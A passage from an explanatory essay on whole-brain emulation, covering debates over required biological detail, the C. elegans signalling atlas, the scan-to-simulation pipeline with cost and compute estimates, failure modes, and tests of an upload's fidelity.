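The economist Robin Hanson argues more generally, in *The Age of Em*, that the physical quantities that carry the brain's signals should be largely isolated from the far more numerous ones that don't, because processing signals is the brain's main function and evolution had reason to make it robust. He points to artificial ears and eyes, which work without reproducing most of the biology they replace, and to spikes, which are easy to distinguish from everything else happening in a cell. He concludes that once researchers understand how each kind of cell handles signals, they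 can emulate the brain cell by cell, because its processing is the sum of what its cells do.

The artificial ear is weaker evidence than Hanson needs. It sends signals to a living brain, which can learn to interpret them even if they are crude. In an upload, the crude parts would make up the entire brain, which would have to learn using those same parts. There was also no selection pressure to keep signalling separate from the rest of the cell if mixing them worked.

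### What a neuron-by-neuron copy might miss

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, collected cases of such mixing in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*. In his first example, breastfeeding, oxytocin neurons in the mother's brain fire together in a burst every few minutes while the baby suckles, and the hormone they release makes the milk flow. The neurons aren't linked by any synapses or electrical junctions that could explain the timing. After experiments had established this puzzle, researchers took another twenty years to build a model that produced the bursts. In their 2008 model, the neurons release oxytocin and other chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals, and the chemicals diffuse through the surrounding tissue.

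A neuron's responses may also depend on what happened hours earlier. People and animals that become nauseous a few hours after eating a new food develop an aversion to it. One proposed mechanism involves two chemical changes in neurons of the insular cortex. They begin 15 to 30 minutes after the taste, and one fades after about three hours, the other after about eight. An experimenter who assumed that only the last few seconds affected such a neuron's responses could not make sense of the data.

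Byrnes argues that a modeller who copies components without understanding their purpose can't tell when the copy is complete, though he does not conclude that an upload must include every molecule. The researchers who studied oxytocin knew what they were trying to reproduce, but a team whose simulated human brain behaves oddly may have no idea which of many omissions is responsible. Byrnes would therefore work out how the brain's algorithms operate and use the scan to fill in one person's memories and habits. Sandberg and Bostrom think a database of components and the local rules by which they change could be enough, although they agree that modellers need some understanding to know which data matter.

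One commenter on his essay wanted to skip most of the biology. Researchers would fill a laboratory with sensors, record everything a mouse senses and does, and train a neural network to make a virtual mouse behave the same way. A second network would then learn to set up such models from brain scans. The result might behave very much like a mouse, but it would be a simulation, and it might fail in situations that never arose in the laboratory.

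Knowing that a mechanism exists also isn't enough to determine how much computation is needed to model it. Modeling the taste aversion might take only two slow variables in some neurons, even though the proteins involved belong to level 7. Chemists have found about 200 substances that take part in changing synapses, but Sandberg and Bostrom note that many may be redundant ways of performing a few basic functions. A level 4 model with a few well-chosen additions could need much less computation than a complete level 7 model, but choosing them well requires the understanding that Byrnes wants.

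Four omissions come up most often:

- **Neuromodulators.** Researchers knew of more than 200 in 2008 and were still finding more. Sandberg and Bostrom considered it probably crucial to model all their interactions, since they affect mood, learning, perception and consciousness.
- **Gap junctions.** These channels join two neurons directly, so current passes between them without a chemical. They seem fairly rare in mammals, but they occur in the retina and a few other places, and they are hard to see because the two membranes are only two nanometres apart.
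- **Glia.** Waves of calcium spread through networks of these cells and affect nearby neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom guessed that including glia in full would multiply storage at least tenfold. With about one non-neuronal cell per neuron, that now looks high unless each glial cell needs much more data than a neuron does. The waves take seconds, so the extra computing would be smaller.
- **Gene expression.** It changes over minutes to hours and helps make changes at synapses last. It also drives the body's daily rhythm. Nobody knows whether a simpler rule for each synapse could stand in for it.

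Linssen and Koene warn against dismissing omissions because each might have only a small effect, and they use intelligence as an example. Geneticists have linked hundreds of places in the genome to scores on intelligence tests. Each has a tiny effect, but together such effects can be large. One gene, COMT, helps break down dopamine in the front of the brain, and a common variant of it is associated with better working memory. An upload with many slight omissions could similarly be noticeably less intelligent than the original, even if no single omission explained the difference.

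How much has to be copied also depends on how long the upload has to last. New neurons take more than a week to affect brain activity, so an emulation that only has to be faithful for a few days could probably ignore them. An uploaded scientist meant to work for years also needs branches and synapses that grow and disappear.

Copying the brain alone may not be enough, because people store some learned control of movement in the spinal cord. An upload attached to a generic cord might be effectively paralysed for subjective months while it relearned that control. The cord has only about 13.5 million neurons, so simulating it would add almost nothing to the computation required, but it would have to be scanned too.

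### The worm's wiring and the worm's signals

In *C. elegans*, researchers can check directly how well wiring predicts signalling. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) called knowledge of the wiring likely necessary, but perhaps not sufficient, for understanding a nervous system. Randi, Sharma and colleagues ran that check across most of the worm's head in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023).

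They engineered worms whose neurons fire in response to purple light and glow when calcium rises inside them, which is a sign of activity. They held each worm still, shone a brief pulse on one neuron every 30 seconds, and recorded how the others responded. In 113 worms they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66% of all possible pairs in the head. By their strict statistical standard, 1,310 of the measured pairs, or about 6%, were functionally connected, meaning that stimulating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other. The signal could have travelled directly or through other cells.

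The researchers then built a model from the wiring diagram. They took the strength of each connection from the anatomy, estimated from gene expression whether it excites or inhibits, and used common assumptions about timing. Pairs that the model predicted would respond strongly did tend to respond more. But its predictions of response size across all pairs had an R² below zero, which is worse than predicting the average response for every pair.

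Randi and colleagues tested whether the wiring was right but the connection strengths were wrong. They adjusted the strengths and signs of the connections to fit their own measurements as well as possible, without adding any connection missing from the diagram. The agreement improved but remained poor.

To look for signals that bypass the wiring, they tested 18 worms with a mutation in the gene *unc-31* that disrupts the release of neuropeptides and some other chemicals that can drift between cells. The mutants had a smaller proportion of functional connections, and their signalling matched the wiring diagram better than normal worms' signalling did, though still not well. Some of the signals missing in the mutants act in less than a second in normal worms, often between neurons with no direct connection. A modeller therefore can't assume that neuropeptides have only slow, diffuse effects.

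These chemicals can even reverse the effect of a connection. The neuron AFD excites its neighbour AIY because of a neuropeptide, although gene expression suggests that AFD can inhibit AIY through the transmitter glutamate.

The experiment has limits. The engineered worms were less active than normal ones and couldn't move during the recordings. Responses varied between trials and animals, sometimes even in direction, so the average map may not describe any single worm. The wiring-based model was fairly simple, and its assumptions about timing may account for part of its failure. The mutants are better evidence than the overall score because they were stimulated and recorded in the same kind of way as the normal worms. Their result shows that signalling outside the wiring explains some of the mismatch, though most of it remains unexplained.

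Within days of the atlas's publication, *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) mapped the worm's neuropeptide signalling. Worm models can now draw on both maps. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) repeated the stimulation experiment in a model of a small core set of neurons involved in crawling. It stimulated the simulated neurons one at a time, measured how far each of the others moved from its resting activity, and compared the resulting map with the one from living worms. Without stimulation, the simulated network settled into a state that favoured forward movement, a bias that earlier research had also found in the worm. Even if this approach succeeds for a core circuit, it may not work for the whole head, where the wiring-based model did so badly.

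For human uploads, the atlas is evidence against relying on a wiring diagram with a strength for each connection, but it doesn't show that anyone must model individual proteins. Adding a second set of connections for neuropeptides, each with its own strength and delay, might fix much of the problem with a modest amount of extra computing, though someone would still have to measure those connections.

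### What measurement allows

A modeller can include only the detail that somebody has measured or can reliably infer. A recent framework, the "measurement-defined emulation scale", is built on this limit. Ruohan Zhang and colleagues proposed it in a review of "digital twin" brains, models of one living person's brain that researchers keep updating with new data. As University of Warwick's *WMG academic leads review on digital twin brains* (2026) explains, the scale relates how faithful such a model can be to three properties of the measurements behind it:

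- *resolution*, or how fine a detail they capture;
- *completeness*, or how much of the brain they cover;
- *updatability*, or how well they can keep up as the brain changes.

The number of simulated neurons does not determine how faithfully a model copies a brain. A model with 86 billion neurons and invented connections would be a less faithful copy than a smaller one with measured connections. Announcements of "human-scale" simulations often give more information about the computer than about any brain.

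The three properties trade off against each other. Destructive scanning offers the best resolution but allows no later updates. MRI can scan a whole living brain repeatedly, but only at low resolution. For a human twin, the review proposes combining detailed microscopy of small regions, statistical maps of cell types and circuits, and MRI of the whole brain.

That combination might predict how a patient's seizures spread, but it could not produce an upload in the sense used here. Most of its synapses would come from statistics about other people, which don't contain the patient's memories. The scale also describes how good a model the available measurements can support, so it can't be used to decide how good a model of a person has to be.

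### Removing one detail at a time

Researchers could use small animals to find out which details matter. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with more detail than may prove necessary. Researchers would record a living worm, fish larva or fly, then map the same animal's wiring and molecules and build the most complete model they can. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested something similar in 2008, using a very detailed model as a gold standard for judging simpler ones.

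The researchers would then remove one kind of detail, such as neuropeptides, and refit everything that remains, to give the simpler model the best chance of compensating. They would compare the two versions on data not used to fit either one, including the effects of silencing a neuron or giving the animal a drug. If the simpler model predicts just as well, they can leave neuropeptides out for that purpose. If it fails, the pattern of failures shows what the neuropeptides were doing. The *unc-31* experiment was similar, but it removed a kind of signalling from the animal and tested whether a model without that signalling then fitted better.

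The comparison has to run long enough to detect slow effects. A model could lack the chemistry behind taste aversion and still get the same score in a 30-second test. It would fail only if the test involved feeding the animal, making it ill hours later and offering it the same food the next day.

Removing details one at a time can also mislead, because one mechanism may compensate for the loss of another. A model might work without glia or without gene expression but fail without both. Ten kinds of detail give 45 pairs to test and 1,024 possible combinations, and the model must be fitted separately for each. That is realistic for a worm but much less so for a mouse.

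Not every answer from worms, fish and flies will carry over to people. A worm may depend heavily on gap junctions that most of the human brain does without, and studying worms can't show what a person needs to remember a conversation from thirty years ago. It would be reckless to leave a detail out of a human model if it proves essential in all three animals. Even if it proves dispensable in all three, it would still need testing in a mammal before anyone left it out.

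## From a living brain to a running model

Once a team has chosen a level of detail, it has to measure one particular brain and turn the measurements into a running model. The usual plan has six steps: record the brain's activity, preserve the tissue, image it, trace the neurons in the images, infer the functional parameters, and run the model. Recording has to come first because the later steps destroy the brain.

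Nobody has yet taken one animal's whole brain through all six steps. The Allen Institute, a non-profit research organisation, reported in May 2026 that scientists think they could fully emulate a larval zebrafish and a fruit fly in three to eight years. It estimated that a human emulation was a few decades away.

### Recording the brain while it is alive

Modellers use some recordings to work out how neurons behave and hold back others to check the finished model. Ideally, the recordings would cover every neuron, catch every spike and run for days while the animal behaved normally. Existing methods can't do all of this at once.

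Calcium imaging, which Randi and colleagues used to watch worm neurons glow, covers the most neurons, but the glow changes slowly. With GCaMP7f, a common glowing protein, it takes about 60 milliseconds to reach half its peak and another 150 to fall by half, so several one-millisecond spikes can blur into a single flash. Voltage imaging uses proteins that respond directly to the membrane's voltage and can catch single spikes. Its signal is much fainter, and the bright light it needs damages cells, so a session typically lasts only minutes. Electrodes time spikes very precisely, but only in nearby cells, usually a few hundred to a few thousand at once.

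Zanichelli and colleagues found no recording of any species that captured more than 90% of the neurons at once with every spike resolved. These are among the widest recordings they describe in which researchers could tell single cells apart:

| Animal | Neurons | Coverage | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | About 150 neurons in the head | 1.7 images a second, 16 minutes per animal |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | More than 70,000 | About 1 image a second for two hours, head held still |
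| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Roughly the top third of the brain | 8 to 12 images a second, poor view of deeper cells |
| Mouse | 70 million | Up to 1 million, all in the cortex | 2 images a second, head held still |

The fly is harder to record than the fish, although their brains are similar in size, because air-filled tubes in the fly's brain scatter and distort light. One team surgically removed some of these tubes and imaged the whole brain 28 times a second. But each point in the images was about 10 micrometres deep, and a typical cell body in the central brain is only 2 to 6 micrometres across, so the team could not tell neighbouring cells apart. In fish, researchers have used voltage imaging to record 25,000 to 33,000 neurons at more than 200 images a second, though they presented data from only one fish.

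Light scatters so much in a mouse's brain that microscopes can distinguish single cells only in the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Light scatters in human brains too, and it would be unethical to engineer a person's neurons to glow just to record them. During brain operations, surgeons have recorded about 100 neurons at once through a single probe, for 10 to 20 minutes. Implants such as Neuralink's, which has 1,024 electrodes, can record for far longer but still record only a tiny part of the brain.

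Zanichelli and colleagues expect that complete recordings of a human brain at this resolution will never be possible. Public archives hold about 3.3 million neuron-hours of single-neuron recordings from animals. Recording all 86 billion neurons in a human brain for one minute would produce 1.4 billion neuron-hours, more than 400 times as much. A human upload would therefore have to rely on a sparse sample of the person's own brain activity and on rules that researchers had learned from other brains.

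Chemical signals are harder still to record. Researchers have working sensors for about 12 to 15 neuromodulators and neuropeptides, out of hundreds.

Bad recordings can look like good ones. A neuron that stays dark may be quiet, or it may not be making enough of the glowing protein. Filming more neurons with a scanning laser leaves less time for each, which adds noise. If researchers match a recorded cell to the wrong cell in the scan, they will attribute one neuron's activity to its neighbour. A model fitted to recordings from an animal with its head held still may predict the rest of that session well but fail to predict its brain activity during hunting or fighting, which the animal had no chance to do while being recorded.

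### Preserving the tissue

In animal experiments, researchers pump fixative through the blood vessels as the animal dies. The fixative binds proteins together and holds the brain's structure in place. The researchers then remove the brain and either stain it with heavy metals such as osmium for electron microscopy or embed it in a gel for expansion microscopy. They have to plan for the imaging at this stage, because a stain that makes membranes easy to see may not show which receptors are in them.

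They also have to cut larger brains into slabs, so that chemicals can soak through and several microscopes can work in parallel. Slabs one millimetre thick give reliable results in small brains, but cutting them gets harder as the brain gets bigger. A human brain about 167 millimetres long would need some 166 cuts. An axon (a neuron's long output fibre) running from front to back would cross every cut, and software would have to match the severed ends at each one.

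The largest finely imaged piece of human brain came from epilepsy surgery, so researchers could preserve it soon after it left a living patient. They can't get a whole brain this way. When the heart stops, cells start to swell and break down, and blocked vessels can keep fixative out of patches of tissue. This damage is visible under a microscope as burst membranes or blurred regions. Lost molecules are a worse problem because a synapse may look intact even after its receptors have washed away or broken down. A person could have her brain preserved and leave the scanning to a later generation, but that carries its own risks.

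### Imaging it

The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide, and the gap between two cells at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres. An ordinary light microscope blurs anything smaller than about 250 nanometres. To follow axons and find synapses, researchers generally want voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres across.

Electron microscopes reach this resolution by using a beam of electrons instead of light. Some pass the beam through sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick. Others image the surface of a block, shave off a thin layer and image the new surface. Nearly all existing connectomes come from these machines, and the sums for a mouse are at least imaginable. Its brain, at about 500 cubic millimetres, contains 5 × 10^17 voxels of 10 nanometres. The fastest microscopes split their beam into 91 and can average up to 200 million voxels a second over a long run. Twenty of them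 would need

5 × 10^17 / (20 × 200,000,000) = 125 million seconds, or about four years.

A human brain is about 2,400 times larger. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that scanning one within a decade would take 30,000 electron microscopes.

The resulting images show a neuron's shape in great detail but very little of its chemistry. They give limited evidence about whether a synapse excites or inhibits and almost none about which receptors and ion channels it has, and they often don't show gap junctions. All of these affect the functional parameters.

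Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue so that a light microscope can resolve finer detail. Researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells in water and pulls everything apart evenly. Because light microscopes can detect fluorescent labels, the same images can show both structure and chosen proteins. Using a method called LICONN, Tavakoli and colleagues (2025) expanded mouse cortex about 16-fold and resolved details of about 20 nanometres sideways and 50 in depth. They traced neurons about as accurately as the best electron microscopy projects. They also labelled proteins that distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses, and others that reveal gap junctions between astrocytes, a kind of glial cell.

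LICONN imaged about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that speed, one microscope would need about 370 years to image a mouse brain, compared with about 80 years for one of the 91-beam electron microscopes. But LICONN used a standard, fairly cheap microscope, while the electron microscopes cost millions of dollars each. Handling the tissue may be the harder problem. A 16-fold expansion in every direction multiplies volume by 4,096, so a mouse brain would fill two litres and a human brain about five cubic metres. Researchers would expand the brain slice by slice, and nobody has shown that thousands of expanded slices would still fit together.

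For an upload, the molecular labels are probably worth the slower imaging, because a team that leaves them out will have to guess much of the same information later. X-ray microscopes, a third option, can image thick samples without destroying them. A group of laboratories called SYNAPSE plans to map a whole human brain this way, but at a resolution of 300 nanometres, which is too coarse to show single synapses.

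Storage is also a problem. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the raw images of a human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, or 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes. Their project's web page gives half as much, which would match storing one byte per voxel instead of two. Compression software has shrunk electron microscope images up to 128-fold without spoiling the tracing, which would reduce the first estimate to about 16 to 22 million terabytes.

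### Tracing and proofreading

Software traces each neuron through the stack of images, and people correct its mistakes. In a split, the software loses a branch, leaving a fragment with no cell body. In a merge, it joins two neurons into one, which may then have two cell bodies. A missing or extra cell body is easy to spot, but a small branch attached to the wrong neighbour can look normal.

Better software has made correction much faster. In 2018, tracing a neuron in the first complete set of fly brain images took 11.2 hours of human work on average. The FlyWire project, which traced all 140,000 or so neurons in a fly's brain, brought this down to about 19 minutes. Human neurons are larger and more tangled. In the cubic millimetre of human cortex, expert reviewers spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron, and the first release included only 104 corrected cells out of about 16,000. At that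 rate, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take 300 billion hours, or 150 million people working full time for a year.

The cost of reconstructing a neuron, including preparation, imaging and tracing, fell from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 each, a mouse's neurons would cost $7 billion and a human's $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the same project, sets budget thresholds of $1 billion for a mouse connectome and $100 billion for a human one. Those budgets allow about $14 per mouse neuron and $1.16 per human neuron. The summary projects a cost of around $1 per neuron by 2030.

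That projection deserves caution because the trend comes from worms, flies and fish. Brain volume per neuron is about eight times as large in a mouse as in a zebrafish larva, and about 17 times as large in a human. A dollar that covers imaging and proofreading for one fish neuron therefore won't cover even the imaging for a human one. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that proofreading makes up more than 95% of the cost of a large project, but they also say that the latest AI tools have brought it down to about the cost of imaging. If the newer claim holds for whole mammalian brains, imaging becomes the next obstacle.

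Cheap tracing also has to be accurate. Suppose the finished map gets 0.1% of synapses wrong in a brain with 100 trillion of them:

100 trillion × 0.001 = 100 billion wrong synapses

100 billion / 86 billion neurons ≈ 1.2 wrong synapses per neuron

One mistake among a neuron's 1,200 or so synapses would probably do no harm, since living brains gain and lose synapses anyway.

But tracing errors aren't spread so evenly, because when the software loses a branch, it loses every synapse on it. If each lost branch carried 500 synapses, 200 million lost branches would account for the same 100 billion errors. More than 99% of neurons would then keep all their outputs, while 200 million would lose a large share of theirs.

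The longer an axon is, the more likely the tracing software is to lose it. Suppose the software has a one-in-a-million chance of losing an axon between one image and the next, with images 20 nanometres apart. An axon that runs straight through a millimetre of tissue crosses 50,000 images and has a 95% chance of being traced intact. One that runs 10 centimetres across the brain crosses 5 million images and has a less than 1% chance. A map could therefore look almost perfect in every small sample checked, yet leave distant regions of the brain cut off from each other.

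Barcoding could repair many of these breaks. Researchers use viruses to give each neuron genes for its own combination of proteins, so software can recognise the same neuron on both sides of a gap. PRISM, a system from the research organisation E11 Bio, uses 18 such proteins and made automatic tracing eight times more accurate in mouse tissue. However, neurons have to be alive to make the proteins, so a person who wanted to be uploaded would need the gene treatment before she died. One of the better viruses that doctors could inject into the blood reaches only 5 to 20% of cells in the brain.

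### Inferring how the parts behave

After tracing, the team has a connectome but still lacks the functional parameters. Recordings of normal activity help estimate them, but many different sets of values often fit the recordings equally well.

A toy example shows why. Suppose neuron B receives input from neurons A and C, and its firing rate is

B = aA + cC

where a and c are the strengths of the two connections. Suppose also that one sense organ drives both A and C, so they always fire at the same rate. The recordings then reveal only the sum a + c. If the sum is 1, the strengths could be 1 and 0, or 0.5 and 0.5, or 3 and −2. The connectome confirms that both connections exist but can't choose between these values, and neither can another thousand hours of the same kind of recording.

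If a researcher makes A fire on its own, B's response gives *a* directly. This is why Zanichelli and colleagues so strongly emphasize perturbation, which means activating or silencing chosen neurons and measuring what follows. The usual tool is optogenetics, which controls neurons with light, as in the worm experiments. Researchers can also use patch clamping on a few cells at a time, sealing a fine glass pipette to each cell to control its voltage and measure its currents.

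Passive data can still be useful, since a richer set of experiences might make A and C behave differently without any intervention, but this approach takes a lot of data. Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict activity for up to about 20 seconds. Extrapolating from these results, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that predicting about two minutes would require recordings from some 8,400 worms. Even then, the resulting model might be a simulation rather than an emulation.

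Perturbing every pair of neurons soon becomes impractical too. The fly's 140,000 neurons form about 20 billion ordered pairs. Pospisil and colleagues (2024) propose using the connectome to shorten the list. Only about 0.01% of pairs share a synapse, so about 2 million remain if the rest have no direct effect on each other. That is still more than 80 times as many as Randi and colleagues measured in the worm. The shortcut could also miss pairs that matter, because some worm neurons affect each other through drifting chemicals without a synapse.

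A brain model can produce realistic firing rates even when some of its connections are wrong or missing. Researchers at the Allen Institute adjusted the connections in a model of mouse visual cortex until the simulated neurons fired at realistic rates. Rimehaug and colleagues (2023) later found that current did not flow through the model's layers as it does in real cortex. To correct this, they had to change the strengths of connections and add feedback from other areas.

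Researchers can't perturb billions of neurons in the person being uploaded, so they would have to learn general rules for inferring behaviour from structure in animals, where they can measure both, and then apply those rules to the person's scan. They could check some of the rules on living human tissue removed during surgery. But the rules might give two synapses the same strength because they look alike, even though the person's history has made them behave differently. Each value would then be plausible for a human brain, but the upload would be closer to an average person than the original was.

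### Running the model

A computer moves a brain model forward in small steps. The step has to be short compared with the fastest process in the model. Take a voltage V that decays towards zero with time constant τ. The simplest method calculates its value after a step of length Δt as

V_new = V × (1 − Δt/τ)

If τ is 20 milliseconds and the step is 1 millisecond, the voltage shrinks to 95% of its previous value at each step, which is almost exactly right. If τ is 0.4 milliseconds, as it might be for a fast ion channel, the multiplier is −1.5. The voltage then flips sign and grows at each step: 1, −1.5, 2.25, −3.4. An operator might mistake the resulting burst of activity for a seizure, but it comes entirely from the arithmetic. Halving the step repeatedly is a good test, because a real property of the model should remain as the step shrinks. More stable methods allow longer steps but need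 more computation per step.

Numerical precision matters most for learning. A common two-byte format can represent 1 and about 1.001 but nothing in between. If an experience should strengthen a synapse from 1 to 1.0002, the computer rounds the result back to 1, so the synapse never changes even if the experience recurs a thousand times. Four-byte numbers avoid this problem but take up twice the memory.

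The model also needs learning rules. In a widely used one, a synapse gets stronger when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weaker when it fires just after, and the change shrinks as the gap between the two spikes grows. Used alone, this rule tends to keep strengthening synapses, because a stronger synapse makes the receiving neuron more likely to fire just after the sending one, which strengthens the synapse again. Living brains have slower processes that bring activity back to normal, and an upload will need them too. But a scan captures a single moment and can't show how fast any of these processes run. Researchers cannot yet reliably follow wiring changes in a living brain, so the rules would have to come from small experiments on other brains.

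Finally, the model needs senses and a body, real or simulated. In a living animal, each movement changes what the animal senses next. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began simulating *C. elegans* in 2011, for years sent signals from neurons to muscles but not back. BAAIWorm (2024), which has 136 simulated neurons and 96 muscles, sends signals in both directions, and its worm follows a chemical trail in a realistic zigzag. When the researchers deleted connections between the neurons, the worm moved forward less well, which is some evidence that the neural model controlled its movement.

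Realistic movement alone is weak evidence that a brain model is accurate. Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) built a detailed simulated fly body that walks and flies convincingly, but it runs on an artificial neural network trained on the movements of real flies, not on a model of a fly's brain. Developers of a human upload would also have to supply hormones, hunger and the other signals that a body sends to its brain. The simulated body and its surroundings would have to run at the same speed as the brain model, even if that were 60 times slower than life.

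### Memory and communication

Storing one four-byte number for each of 100 trillion synapses takes

100 trillion × 4 bytes = 400 terabytes

before the model includes any molecular state. It also has to record where each synapse leads. Numbering 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits, or five bytes in practice, which adds another 500 terabytes unless the programmers find a shorter way of writing the addresses. With 288 gigabytes on the largest of the graphics chips mentioned earlier, the 400 terabytes alone would fill almost 1,400 of them.

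The chips then have to exchange spikes. Even if each neuron fires only once a second, the model has to deliver 100 trillion signals a second, many of them to synapses stored on other chips. If the model runs in real time with one-millisecond steps, each chip has one millisecond to update its neurons and receive spikes from the others. A chip can finish its arithmetic within that time and still have to wait for data.

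This is why memory and communication are likely to limit simple human-scale models before arithmetic does. Storing the 1,300 to 2,600 terabytes estimated earlier from mouse neurons would take about 4,500 to 9,000 chips, while the arithmetic for the same neurons would take fewer than 3,500 if each chip managed 10^14 operations a second. However, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure on its web page of about 10^19 operations a second for a human brain, roughly 30 times the top of the range calculated from mouse neurons. It still names memory and communication as the main bottlenecks, but if that figure is right, arithmetic could be just as serious a constraint. Modelling the chemistry inside each cell would increase the demands on memory, communication and arithmetic.

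### The largest simulations

The Digital Twin Brain, with 86 billion neurons, had the most neurons of any model that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed in 2025. Its 47.8 trillion synapses were less than half the lowest usual estimate for a human brain. Lu and colleagues ran it on 14,012 graphics processors. It ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, so simulating a minute of brain activity took between one and two hours.

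The model's builders used MRI and other scans to estimate how many neurons each block of brain tissue contains and how strongly the blocks connect. They treated every neuron as a point. After fitting, the model's activity across the cortex had a correlation of 0.75 with brain scans of people looking at pictures, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. This is a respectable result for a model of brain regions, but the computer chose the individual synapses at random.

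An earlier simulation of the human cerebellum had 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses. It ran 578 times slower than real time on 82,944 nodes of Japan's K supercomputer. Its connections also came from statistics.

Models with more biological detail are much smaller. The Blue Brain Project's simulation of rat cortex, released in 2024, has 4.2 million neurons with branches and ion channels. Its builders had no connectome, so they placed synapses where simulated branches came close together, then removed most of them to match measured densities. The Allen Institute's column of mouse visual cortex has about 230,000 neurons. About 52,000 have detailed shapes, and the rest are points. In May 2026 the Allen Institute still cited that column as its example of what researchers had modelled in the mouse, although it also said supercomputers could run simplified models on the scale of a mammal's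 brain.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* names experimental data as the main barrier to better brain models, ahead of hardware and algorithms. It estimates that emulating an animal with fewer than a million neurons would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. It argues that such a project should come before any attempt on a mammal, because it would show how much a given amount of extra data improves a model.

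### How a failed model would behave

Some failures are obvious as soon as the model starts. Suppose each spike in a brain leads, on average, to 0.98 further spikes. A burst of activity fades to 13% of its size after 100 rounds. If the team has overestimated the strength of every excitatory synapse by 5%, each spike leads to 1.03 others, and the same burst grows about 17-fold over 100 rounds. Underestimating excitation would make activity die out too quickly. Real brains have inhibition that holds activity in check, but the team can miscalibrate inhibition too.

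Other failures take days to appear, or only people who knew the original would notice them. Errors in several steps can cause the same symptom, so the table lists where to look first.

| Sign | Likely causes | A way to narrow them down |
|---|---|---|
| Silence, or activity that soon dies out | Severed axons, weak excitation, missing background input | Stimulate one region and see where the signal stops |
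| Seizure-like activity, with huge numbers of neurons firing together | Weak inhibition, merged neurons, runaway learning, too long a time step | Shorten the step, then switch learning off |
| Drift in habits or skills over days | Wrong learning rates, missing stabilising processes, rounding errors | Run copies with learning on and off |
| Lost memories | Severed branches, wrong synaptic strengths, new learning that overwrites old | Ask again after restoring the first saved state |
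| Disordered mood, sleep or motivation | Missing or miscalibrated neuromodulators, missing signals from the body | Adjust one chemical system at a time |

A brain model can be silent even if the scan succeeded. In a whole-brain fly model that Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, neurons fire only when the researchers stimulate some of them, because every neuron's resting rate is set to zero. Zanichelli and colleagues note that nobody had yet built a fly model in which the whole brain stays active by itself. Setting the rates to zero may be acceptable in a model of how a fly responds to sugar. But a person's brain is active even in sleep, so an upload with the same fault would do nothing between stimuli.

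Memory loss is hard to detect because no one has a complete list of what the person remembered, and the upload may invent memories to fill the gaps. If a memory is missing right after the upload first starts, the cause is probably an error in the scan or in the inferred synapse strengths. If the upload remembers something at first but forgets it a week later, the learning rules are the more likely cause, and the operators can recover the memory from the saved state.

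Mood is the hardest sign to interpret. An upload that seems flat or frightened might have too little simulated dopamine, or it might be reacting as the person would to waking up inside a computer. The operators could raise the simulated dopamine and see whether the upload cheered up, but an improvement wouldn't show that the level had been too low, since the same change might well have cheered up the original person.

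## How to test whether an upload is faithful

If an upload seems flat or frightened, its operators can't tell from its behaviour alone whether the model is wrong or the person would have reacted the same way. They have to compare it with the original. Destructive scanning leaves no original, so they must rely on records made while the person was alive.

Zanichelli and colleagues found no standard criteria for such comparisons. They want tests to cover behaviour in a body and responses to controlled disturbances, as well as predictions of brain activity. Such testing can start with single cells and work up to the whole person, because faults are easier to locate in small parts and a neuron can be tested without running a mind.

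| Test | What the testers compare | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single cells | Real and model neurons that receive the same current | The rules for inferring a cell's behaviour from its structure work for these cell types | Whether they also work for this person's cells |
| Circuits | Small pieces of living tissue and model under the same stimulation | Neighbouring cells affect each other correctly | Long-range connections, hormones and anything else that needs a whole brain |
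| Held-out brain activity | The model's predictions and recordings that the modellers did not use for fitting | The model has learned regularities in this brain's activity | Whether it produces them by the right mechanism |
| Perturbation tests | The effects of making the same change to the brain and the model | Causes have the right effects, for the changes tried | Changes that nobody tried |
| Skills | Scores and typical mistakes on standard tests | The upload can do what he could do, and struggles where he did | Whether it is like him in particular, since many people have similar skills |
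| Personal memories | The upload's answers and accounts he sealed before the scan | The upload has information that came from his brain | Memories that nobody thought to ask about |
| Character and values | Choices, and ratings by people who know him | The upload chooses as he did in similar situations | How it would behave with powers he never had |
| Stability over months | Repeated rounds of the earlier tests | The upload can learn and remember without drifting far | Later years, and whether he would have changed in the same way |

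### Records made before the scan

Modellers have to set aside some recordings of the living brain before they start fitting the model, or they will test it on data they used to fit it. For a human, the recordings would cover so few neurons that most of the useful record would consist of what the person said and did.

The person being uploaded should answer many of the questions twice, because nobody answers a long questionnaire the same way each time. The gap between sittings matters, since people remember some of their earlier answers. One workable design is to divide the questions at random into two sets. He answers both sets in March and repeats only the first set in June, just before the scan. The upload answers the second set as soon as it is running. That way, he and the upload each answer questions they remember last seeing three months earlier.

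He should also take some tests after a night without sleep, or after two glasses of wine. The operators can later simulate the same conditions in the upload and see whether its performance falls in the same way. They should give the upload a simulated copy of the room in which he took the tests, so that an unfamiliar setting doesn't cause any differences in the results.

It is worth recording far more about the person before the scan than anyone expects to use, because a team that only thinks of testing the upload's sense of smell a month later will have nothing to compare it with.

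The single-cell tests depend less on him, because they check general rules that researchers learned from other brains.

### Why the spikes need not match

A test that requires every simulated neuron to fire exactly when the real one did can rank a dead neuron above a perfect model.

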